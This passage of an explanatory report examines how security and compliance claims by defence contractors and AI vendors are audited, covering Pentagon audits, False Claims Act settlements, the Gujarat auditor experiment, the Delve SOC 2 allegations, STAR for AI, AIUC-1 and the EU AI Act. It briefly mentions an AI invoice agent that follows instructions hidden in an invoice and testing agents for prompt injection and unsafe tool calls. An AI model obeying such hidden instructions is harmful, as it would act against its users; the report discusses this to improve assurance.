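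Kiteworks scores companies on yes-or-no answers from the same survey. It calls these answers "verifiable facts rather than feelings", but they come from the people whose confidence it distrusts. A survey can show what contractors believe and how their beliefs change, but an inspection is needed to find out whether those beliefs are right.

MeriTalk reports on an August 2026 study in which 63% of contractors that had been through an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. This is far higher than DIBCAC's 25%, but the groups are again very different. Nearly all the contractors in the study had used an outside firm to prepare, and companies that expect to fail have good reason to put off the assessment. The result also depends on how strict the assessors were.

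### Lawsuits as a check

A false score can expose a company to liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, which DoD OIG put at up to $27,018 in 2023. Private citizens, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In October 2021 the Justice Department began an initiative to use the Act against false statements about cybersecurity. By October 2023, DoD OIG had helped with five of the initiative's investigations and found that all five contractors had failed to identify or fix vulnerabilities in time.

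MORSECORP, a defence contractor that agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million, is a rare case where a company's self-reported score can be compared with an outside one. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment*, a software vendor's guide, uses it to illustrate that self-reported scores tend to exceed audited ones. According to the Justice Department's announcement, MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

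In one of two other settlements from 2025, Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 after the Justice Department alleged that it had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist. The allegation was mainly about scope, since the score didn't describe any system on which the university handled Defense Department information. In the other, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold government agencies machines with insecure software while claiming that the software met recognised security standards. Illumina's case is the closest of the three to an AI vendor's position because it concerned a product and not only an internal network. Settlements usually leave such allegations unproven in court.

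Whistleblowers brought all three cases. An employee can know things that an auditor on a short visit would miss, such as that a score covers a system that does not exist. But whistleblowing works only if somebody inside the company knows about the problem and is willing to report it. It also comes late. MORSECORP's score stood for more than two years, and any buyer who relied on it during that time was badly misinformed.

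The Act also doesn't punish honest mistakes. A contractor that deducts too few points because it misunderstands the encryption standard hasn't knowingly lied, although the Act counts reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge. Once the consultant had calculated a score of −142, MORSECORP could correct its own figure, but its later delay became much harder to defend. A company that fears such a result might prefer not to commission an outside review, even though deliberate ignorance is no defence under the Act either.

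### AI companies: not done or not shown?

Much less has been published about AI companies. One of DoD OIG's five audits, from 2020, covered the protection of military AI data and technology, but it assessed only two contractors. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025), the best-known comparison across AI companies, used their own publications instead of inspections. It graded 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises made to the White House from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

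One of the promises was to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft by outsiders and insiders. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The 16 companies scored an average of 17% on this promise, and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that earned points under their grading scheme, so the company may still protect its weights. DoD OIG's auditors watched people log in, compared vulnerability scans and looked at the settings, so when they reported that a contractor hadn't encrypted its workstations, the encryption was missing. The two kinds of result look alike in a table, even though the researchers' scores reflect only what companies have disclosed about their security.

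AI companies have a good reason to disclose less about how they protect model weights than about, for example, their research on social risks, because a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. But this doesn't justify disclosing nothing. A company could name the standard it follows and the firm that last tested its security, and give the date and scope of that test, without revealing much of use to an attacker. It could show the full results to large customers under a confidentiality agreement, as Akka does with its SOC 2 report. If neither publishes anything, a company with good security and a company with none can both score zero, and customers then have no way to reward the one with good security.

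A study that scores public evidence can also overrate a company's security, because a company can earn credit just by publishing a policy. The contractors with unenforced rules about USB drives had policies too. A high score is therefore better evidence that a company communicates well than that its weights are safe.

### How far the defence record applies to AI vendors

The defence findings that apply most directly to AI developers concern ordinary company security. AI developers also have staff accounts, servers and software to patch, and a thief could use a stolen password to get model weights just as easily as weapons data. It makes sense for a customer to ask first about the faults that defence inspectors kept finding, such as missing multifactor authentication and unrepaired vulnerabilities. These are also quick to check in a live demonstration, which is how the auditors checked logins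 for the 2022 report.

Neither DIBCAC's 25% nor the other figures for the department's suppliers can be used to estimate failure rates among AI vendors. Three-quarters of those suppliers are small businesses, and one contractor in the 2019 audit said it lacked multifactor authentication because of the cost to small companies. The largest AI developers can't plausibly give that reason. A start-up selling an agent built on somebody else's model may be more like the small contractors, but it might also run entirely on a large cloud provider's systems and inherit much of their security.

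The defence contractors had clearer criteria and a stronger incentive to be accurate than most AI vendors have. Their 110 requirements are fairly specific and come with a published assessment procedure, whereas an OWASP list of risks has no pass mark. They also submit their scores to a government that can sue them. A vendor that publishes a voluntary mapping with a disclaimer has more room for interpretation and much less to lose, so such mappings are unlikely to be more reliable than the contractors' scores.

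Microsoft's toolkit, however, is easier to check than a contractor's score, because anyone can read its code. A contracting officer had to get into the contractor's network to check a score, and officers mostly didn't try. Open code helps only if someone reads it, and contracting officers seldom used their authority to ask for more evidence.

The defence record contains almost nothing about how AI models behave. SP 800-171 protects the confidentiality of information on a company's systems, so a vendor with a perfect score confirmed by DIBCAC could still sell an agent that follows instructions hidden in an invoice. The closest evidence on that risk is the gap between results on fixed and adaptive tests.

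## Outside auditors: experiments, market studies and failures

The Pentagon's inspectors work for the buyer, so a contractor that dislikes their findings can't replace them. But most outside auditors are hired and paid by the company they audit, so an auditor that reports many faults may lose the client to one that reports few.

Auditors also have reasons to be honest. They can lose their licence or be sued if someone exposes a false report, and a reputation for strictness is worth money because readers of audit reports want strict auditors. But the audited company pays the auditor, and a company with something to hide wants a lenient one, so a reputation for leniency can also be worth money.

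Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that financial accounting, credit ratings, food safety and carbon offsets all depend on auditors hired in this way. They ran a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to find out how much the arrangement distorts reports and whether a different one would help.

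### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

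Audit prices were too low for some auditors to have taken all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants also said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

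The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
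- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

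| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants under the new arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (dust and soot from boiler chimneys), but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit and the repeat readings did not, so the clustering probably wasn't caused by plants meeting the limit as cheaply as possible. The auditors' readings were also too high for some very clean plants, probably because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one.

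In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it. So the new arrangement changed how firms reported, and didn't simply attract more honest ones. Expelling dishonest auditors would have done little good if their replacements had faced the same incentives.

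The plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all the measurable improvement was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on several plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those plants' records of earlier violations.

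The experiment can't show which part of the arrangement mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Reported pollution did jump when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Auditors whose readings had recently been repeated at a plant in the comparison group also became more accurate there. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without repeat checks would let an auditor keep the money and still take a bribe, and repeat checks without assignment would leave lenient auditors with plenty of customers.

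The problem of who hires the auditor applies directly to AI, but the percentages don't. Pollution auditors follow a standard procedure, so a second team repeating a reading can expect a similar number. Whether an attack on an AI agent succeeds depends on the tester's skill and time. If one team broke into the invoice agent and another didn't, that wouldn't show that the second team had lied. Repeat checks would work better on questions with a definite answer, such as whether the product ships with `enforce_list` on.

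Gujarat's regulator also had the power to cut off plants' utilities, and had done so to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. An honest report about a vendor's software may change much less if neither customers nor a regulator will act on it.

### A privacy seal and a deliberately faulty shop

Unlike the Gujarat plants, which had to be audited, software companies often choose whether to seek a seal or certificate, which raises the question of which companies apply. Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, studied TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal for websites. He compared sites with and without the seal, using separate data on which sites were unsafe, for example because they sent spam or offered harmful downloads.

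Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so the difference in risk between shops and simple home pages doesn't fully explain it. He attributes the gap to adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, sites with bad reputations have more reason to apply, because they gain more from it than sites people already trust. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its holders were slightly safer than average.

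The seal didn't necessarily make any site worse, and TRUSTe may have applied its own rules correctly. A site could have an accurate privacy policy that allowed it to send a lot of email. In that case the standard was weaker than visitors assumed, and a more honest auditor wouldn't have helped. A badge for meeting an OWASP list of AI risks could be misunderstood in the same way, because the list has no pass mark. AI vendors with certificates aren't necessarily worse than those without, since large customers often insist on certificates, which gives good vendors a strong reason to get them too.

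Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested certifiers rather than the certificate holders Edelman studied. Online shops that accept cards have to follow the card industry's security standard, and many need regular scans by an approved company. The researchers built an online shop called BuggyCart, with 35 security faults they could switch on and off, and submitted it to six scanning services. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and services issued certificates while the shop still had major faults.

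The researchers then wrote a simple scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, 86% of which had at least one fault that should have made them fail. This is weaker evidence about the quality of certifiers than the BuggyCart test, because a single violation was enough to count and the researchers were looking at the shops from the outside. In the BuggyCart test, they had put the faults there themselves, so they knew what there was to find.

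The sample of six is small, and automated scans are much cheaper and shallower than a proper security assessment, so the result isn't an estimate of how often AI auditors will fail. But the method would work well for testing them. Somebody could give several assessors a copy of the invoice agent with the list check turned off and the overnight jobs unguarded, and see which assessors notice. Like mutation testing, this would measure only whether they find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, but a buyer would still learn more from it than from an assessor's brochure.

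### The accusations against Delve

Many AI companies show customers a SOC 2 report. In 2026, a dispute over how one start-up helped its clients get these reports raised doubts about hundreds of them. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a service company's controls for security and, if the company wants, for related matters such as availability and confidentiality. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

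For the invoice vendor, a Type I auditor might confirm that a procedure exists for removing former employees' accounts. A Type II auditor should pick some employees who left during the period and check when their accounts were closed. Even then, the opinion covers only the controls in scope. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the advisory firm, as saying that a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee".

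Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former Delve client accused the company of faking compliance.

DeepDelver's (2026) central allegation in *Delve* is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence, and that audit firms then signed them. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used one of two firms, Accorp and Gradient, and calls the firms that worked with Delve certification mills. Accorp has denied the allegations. DeepDelver also claims that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence to accept, including minutes of board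 meetings that never happened, and that a client could publish a page describing its security as excellent before doing any work.

If the auditors did sign conclusions that Delve had written, they weren't meaningfully independent. An auditor has to design its own tests, weigh the evidence and reach its own opinion. A company that both prepares a client's controls and drafts the conclusions about them is assessing its own work, even if another firm signs the report.

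DeepDelver has an obvious grievance and writes under a pseudonym, so readers can't judge the writer's record or motives. But DeepDelver also admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. This unflattering admission makes the account of the client's side more believable. It also shows that the client, much like the plants in Gujarat, wanted a clean report quickly and cheaply.

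The price also recalls Gujarat. DeepDelver describes an opening offer of $15,000 for SOC 2. When the client mentioned a competitor, the price fell to $6,000 and the offer grew to include ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else were free, $6,000 would pay only $30 an hour for the penetration test. DeepDelver says the company received a vulnerability scan but no penetration test. This account comes from one side of a sales conversation, and start-ups do sell at a loss to win customers, but such an offer should prompt a buyer to ask who will do the work.

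The strongest public evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. According to IANS, an analysis found nearly identical boilerplate in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical mistakes. The auditor's conclusion was identical in all 259 Type II reports, with the same word missing from one sentence.

Some of this similarity would be normal. Accountants use standard wording for their opinions so that readers can spot departures, and two honest reports by the same firm can share whole pages. The repeated mistakes show that the reports came from a common template, but not who wrote it or whether an auditor did any testing before signing. A template could also explain why a draft already contained a conclusion. The more serious allegations are that conclusions existed before the observation period had ended, when nobody could yet know whether the controls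 would work throughout it, and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the signed reports, the dates of each draft and the auditors' working papers.

Delve denied the accusations. According to TechInformed, it said on 20 March that it doesn't carry out audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. It described the allegedly fake evidence as standard templates. "We have never signed an audit report," it added, in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a smear campaign by a malicious attacker, based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots.

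Delve's statement that it never signed a report doesn't contradict the main allegation, that auditors signed what Delve had written. Delve's point about templates is stronger, since every company in this business supplies sample policies, and a customer who accepts one without putting it into practice shares the blame. Sample meeting minutes are harder to defend than a sample policy, because a policy describes what a company intends to do, while minutes record what happened.

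On 24 March, Delve offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, along with engagement letters from the auditors. A customer could at least learn from an engagement letter who the auditor is and what it has agreed to do. But if Delve pays for the re-audit, and especially if it also picks the firm, the new auditor has the same reason to please Delve as the old one allegedly had.

#### LiteLLM and the aftermath

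In the same weeks, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's software to AI models from different suppliers. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials through Delve. The malicious versions collected login details from the machines that installed them. Engineers noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed their computers.

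Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Apostol traces the breach to a compromised software dependency, while Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* describes attackers who took over the maintainers' accounts and published new versions outside the normal release process. These could be two stages of the same attack if the dependency gave the attackers the maintainers' passwords.

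The breach doesn't show that LiteLLM's reports were false. Attackers sometimes break into companies that have had careful audits, and an auditor who had checked every control in scope might never have looked at how the open-source package reached the public. Customers also couldn't have learned from an honest SOC 2 report whether the next version was safe to install. But the breach did make LiteLLM's credentials awkward to defend. LiteLLM dropped Delve and said it would seek new credentials through another company, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*.

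Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. According to Hills, in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar said only that the two had parted ways. Insight Partners, which led a $32 million investment in Delve, deleted posts about it and later restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. These decisions don't establish fraud, because investors and customers can cut ties on suspicion. By April 2026, Delve had lost an important backer and at least one well-known customer over the accusations, which it was still contesting.

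The uncertainty was itself a problem for customers holding the reports, which looked normal, named an outside auditor and gave a clean opinion. IANS advises these customers to compare the conclusions with how their security actually operates, and to treat a control as unproven if the auditor reached a conclusion before testing finished.

### Who checks the assessors

Accreditation is supposed to keep unqualified or careless auditors from reaching customers. The US Defense Department's certification programme, CMMC, relies on private firms to assess contractors against the 110 requirements for protecting sensitive information. A non-profit, the Cyber AB, decides which firms may do this. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how carefully the Cyber AB made those decisions.

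The auditors randomly picked 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023 and compared their files with the programme's 12 conditions. Ten conditions were in order, including background checks, insurance and a review for foreign ownership. The auditors found problems with the other two, which concern the assessors' conduct and competence.

Two firms had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file. The Cyber AB's chief executive thought the documents might have disappeared when the organisation moved to a new computer system. Without them, the Cyber AB couldn't enforce the rule that lets it expel a firm for breaking the code. At four firms, the Cyber AB hadn't verified that the person in charge of quality control was certified. The department had told the Cyber AB about that requirement but never put it in writing, and the Cyber AB didn't think the job needed technical skills.

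The Cyber AB also had to confirm that each firm had a certified lead assessor and a certified quality lead. If the firm said they were employees, the Cyber AB asked for their work email addresses and accepted any that matched the firm's usual format. This is weak evidence, because an address can stay active after someone leaves the firm and doesn't show what the person does. The Cyber AB accepted seven lead assessors and ten quality leads this way. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Cyber AB hadn't adequately checked the staff of any of the 11 firms.

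Each firm must also pass a government assessment of its own security against the same 110 requirements. One applicant, which later complained to the department's hotline, failed 23 requirements and had never carried out a risk assessment. The Inspector General's staff watched three other assessments and agreed with the government assessors on all but one requirement, which was to disable accounts that nobody has used for a set period. The staff thought two of the three firms should have failed because of it.

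One of those firms had two employees and had never set a period. The government assessors passed it because it seemed to meet the intent of the rule, but the department later accepted that they were wrong to do so. The other firm's procedure covered individual accounts but not shared ones. The department replied that the firm's cloud service didn't allow shared accounts, so there was nothing to disable, and the Inspector General asked for documents to prove it. Trained people watching the same assessment against the same specific requirement had reached different results. Assessors of AI agents, working from much vaguer requirements, are likely to disagree more often.

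The Inspector General blamed the lapses on the department, which had no process for checking the Cyber AB's decisions. The department intended to rely on ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard for accreditation bodies. The Cyber AB's original contract required it to meet that standard by April 2023. The department then changed the deadline to two years after the programme took effect, which meant December 2026 at the earliest, and the Cyber AB could keep authorising firms in the meantime.

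By the time of the January 2025 report, the department had completed one of the ten recommendations and agreed how to deal with four more. The other five were unresolved, including a proposal to check employment records instead of email addresses. The department did say that every firm would need to be authorised again before starting assessments under the new programme, and that a certified assessor from outside the assessment team would have to review each report.

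The audit found missing checks but didn't show that the assessors were bad. All 11 firms may have had competent people, and the Inspector General didn't test whether any firm had passed a contractor that should have failed. For AI, the main lesson is that an accredited auditor is only as well vetted as the accreditor's procedures allow, and customers normally can't see those procedures.

The department pays the Cyber AB nothing under their contract, and the firms that apply pay it an application fee and an activation fee. An accreditor that turns firms away therefore loses income, much as an auditor does when it loses a client. The Inspector General reported no sign that this influenced any decision, but a scheme for AI auditors could avoid the concern by paying the accreditor from another source.

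### Appointment, pay, repeat checks and access

Limiting how long a plant could keep the same auditor wasn't enough in Gujarat, where auditors falsified 29% of readings while a three-year limit was in force. A plant that has to change auditors can still choose another lenient one. Having someone else choose the auditor addresses the problem more directly. A regulator can do this where audits are compulsory, as some proposals would make them for frontier AI developers. An AI vendor that wants a voluntary report can refuse an auditor it doesn't like, so someone the vendor needs, such as a large customer, an insurer or an online marketplace, would have to press it to accept an assigned auditor.

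Random assignment depends on the auditors being roughly interchangeable. That was a reasonable assumption for measuring soot, but few firms are good at attacking AI agents, and some of those may also work for the vendor's competitors. A customer could instead draw up a short list of qualified firms and pick one at random, or let the vendor object to a firm for stated reasons. The customer should also ask who introduced the auditor. If a compliance platform sends an audit firm most of its business, the firm may be more anxious to please the platform than to please any single client. IANS recommends asking about such ties and about how many clients the auditor takes on each year.

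The source of the fee matters less if the vendor can't withhold it. A vendor could pay into a fund held by the customer or a trade body, which would pay the auditor a fixed amount regardless of the findings. The fee also has to cover the work. The central fund in Gujarat paid auditors nearly twice what plants had been paying, so honest audits will probably look expensive to companies used to cheap ones. Small AI vendors would find the fees hardest to afford, and a scheme that priced them out would favour large companies without necessarily making anybody safer.

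Rechecking even a sample of an auditor's results can be useful. If someone independently rechecks a random one in five, an auditor who falsifies ten results has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. For software, the second team needs the same version and settings as the first, so the vendor has to keep a copy of exactly what the auditor tested. When the two teams disagree about an attack, the reason will often be innocent, but a false statement about a setting or a log is easier to prove. Failed rechecks also need to have consequences for the auditor. Gujarat's auditors knew that their accuracy would affect their pay, but an auditor with no such prospect could treat a failed recheck as a mere nuisance.

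Planted faults are a cheaper way to check an auditor when nobody knows which faults a product really has. The party that appoints the auditor could add a few to a test copy of the product, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their shop, and count how many the auditor reports. Auditors may object that this wastes time they could spend on real faults, but a handful in each assessment would probably be enough. The vendor would have to remove them before anybody used the software.

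Even an honest, well-paid auditor can miss a fault if the vendor controls what it sees. A scanner that tests an online shop from outside can't read the shop's code, and an auditor given only screenshots can't tell what the vendor left out. To assess the invoice agent, an auditor would need a working installation with a customer's settings, permission to attack it, and the source code, to find every route to a tool. The auditor should choose its own samples and take logs and settings directly from the running system. IANS advises customers to get written confirmation that the auditor designed and carried out its own tests.

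Access usually comes with a confidentiality agreement, because a report on how to break into a product would help attackers. But the agreement may also let the vendor decide which results anyone else sees. If the vendor commissions three audits and publishes only the best one, customers will get a favourable picture even if all three auditors reported truthfully. The agreement should therefore let the auditor confirm publicly that the audit took place, which version it covered and whether it found serious faults that the vendor hasn't fixed.

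## When AI schemes and laws require an outside assessment

A vendor can normally assess its own AI product. It needs an independent assessor if a law requires one, or if it wants a certificate that requires one. The EU's AI Act requires one for some high-risk systems, but the duties behind that requirement don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, vendors in seven of the Act's eight sensitive areas of use will generally be able to assess their own systems.

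### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance lists AI services in its public registry through its STAR for AI programme. The programme has two levels, both based on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and the accompanying questionnaire.

At Level 1, the vendor answers the questionnaire about its own service. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says that this involves no third-party audit. Even if the invoice vendor described `call_tool` accurately in its answers, no auditor would check whether the shipped settings turn it on.

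A vendor can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted by having its answers scored automatically. *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks* (Knowles, 2025) describes the original version, for cloud providers. A language model grades each answer against a standard scoring scheme, and the vendor privately receives a score for every question, with advice on what to improve. The vendor can then revise its answers and try again. Alliance members can do this for free as often as they like, while others pay $595 and can resubmit ten times. The Alliance extended the tool to its AI questionnaire in November 2025.

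The tool grades the vendor's written answers. These may describe evidence, but Knowles mentions no step in which the tool inspects the product, its settings or its logs. If the invoice vendor didn't know that overnight jobs bypass the list, it could earn a high score for describing, clearly and specifically, a safeguard that an attacker can avoid.

Automated scoring still has some value because it should catch vague answers that a busy customer might accept, and the feedback may prompt a vendor to fix a real gap. But a score can also rise between attempts because the vendor reworded its answers, and customers who see only the badge can't tell whether a gap was fixed. The Alliance also licenses the scoring rubric and prompts to makers of compliance software, so a vendor could have its drafts graded before submitting them.

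The Alliance calls the result a "Level 1 certification", with or without the badge. Under ISO/IEC's definitions it is a self-declaration, because no third party has attested to anything, so a buyer who sees "certification" in the registry also needs to check the level.

Level 2 involves an outside assessor, but what that assessor judges has changed. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), the first version required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, a completed questionnaire and an automated score. The certifier examined how the vendor managed AI, but the vendor described its own security controls. The vendor could answer "YES" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them with a plan and a date for closing them. Under NIST's assessment rule, any such gap would make the control "other than satisfied".

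Vendors now have several routes to Level 2. They can start from ISO/IEC 42001, or extend an existing certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, to cover the Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls. The Alliance's *STAR for AI FAQ* (2025) also names SOC 2 as a basis. On the ISO/IEC 42001 route, the Alliance says, the certificate shows that a management system exists, and the added assessment shows that the vendor has implemented the further controls. Two Level 2 listings can therefore rest on quite different evidence, so a buyer should ask for the date and the route. An assessor may well read the vendor's own penetration-test reports, but the Alliance doesn't list an attack by the assessor as a step on any route.

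### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

A company can itself declare that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate has to come from an outside certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what those certifiers must do and what their auditors must know about AI. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Under that standard, certificates normally run for three years and the certifier returns at least once a year.

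At the invoice vendor, an auditor might read the procedure for approving new tools, pick several tools engineers added during the year, and ask who reviewed each one. This could reveal that engineers had skipped a review. It probably wouldn't reveal the unguarded scheduler, because the auditor is checking how the company makes decisions and isn't required to attack the agent.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard written for AI agents, and its testing does include attacks. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched it in 2025. AIUC-1's controls cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps the client close any gaps and then runs technical tests, including tests for prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An independent audit of the evidence follows.

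Auditors describe their role differently. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1, says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI, a British certifier, says it audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Both firms are advertising a service, so a buyer would do better to read the audit report than these descriptions. An auditor who read the invoice agent's configuration should notice that `enforce_list` was off, but one who read only the policy on tool approval would not.

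The number of prompts alone is weak evidence of how thorough the testing was, because a fixed set of several thousand could miss what a skilled person finds in an afternoon. The buyer should ask whether the testers adjusted their attacks after studying the agent.

AIUC-1 certificates expire sooner than ISO/IEC 42001 ones. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, a certificate is valid for 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months to stay valid. This schedule is better suited to software that changes constantly, although a vendor can still release several versions between tests.

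AIUC has a conflict of interest because it wrote the standard, helps clients close their gaps and then tests whether the gaps are closed. The separate auditor reduces this conflict only if it questions AIUC's test results as well as the client's documents. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so at least some of its business doesn't depend on AIUC. One argument for involving an underwriter is that an insurer that has to pay when an agent fails has a financial reason to test it strictly, which an ordinary auditor lacks.

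### The EU AI Act: who may judge a high-risk system

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, employment, education and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. Annex I lists the product laws.

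The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. According to *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, providers in seven of the eight areas (all except biometrics) use internal control, a procedure in which no outside body takes part.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure's steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation. This is a first-party assessment, but a provider that gets it wrong risks a fine under the Act.

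Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards (European standards written to support a particular law) or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

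For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied the relevant standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps this option, provided that the manufacturer also applies standards or specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Adding an AI safety component to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to hire an assessor.

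The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because paying suppliers isn't one of the eight areas. Its vendor could expose customers to large fraud losses without being required to carry out a conformity assessment. If the vendor adapted the agent to sort job applications, it would probably need to carry out an assessment, but could do so itself.

#### The postponed dates

The duties for the eight areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union says it delayed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

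A vendor that claims in December 2026 to have passed the Act's high-risk assessment has therefore gone through it early and voluntarily. That may be a good sign, but the customer should ask which requirements and standards the vendor used, since several standards were still missing.

#### The duty to resist attacks

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection seems to fit the description of an input designed to make the model err, though the article doesn't mention it by name.

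The article requires the safeguards to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no success rate or test method. To use Carnahan and Phelps's example, this is like requiring a strong pipe without specifying a pressure. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. compare these provisions with machine learning research and find shortcomings in them.

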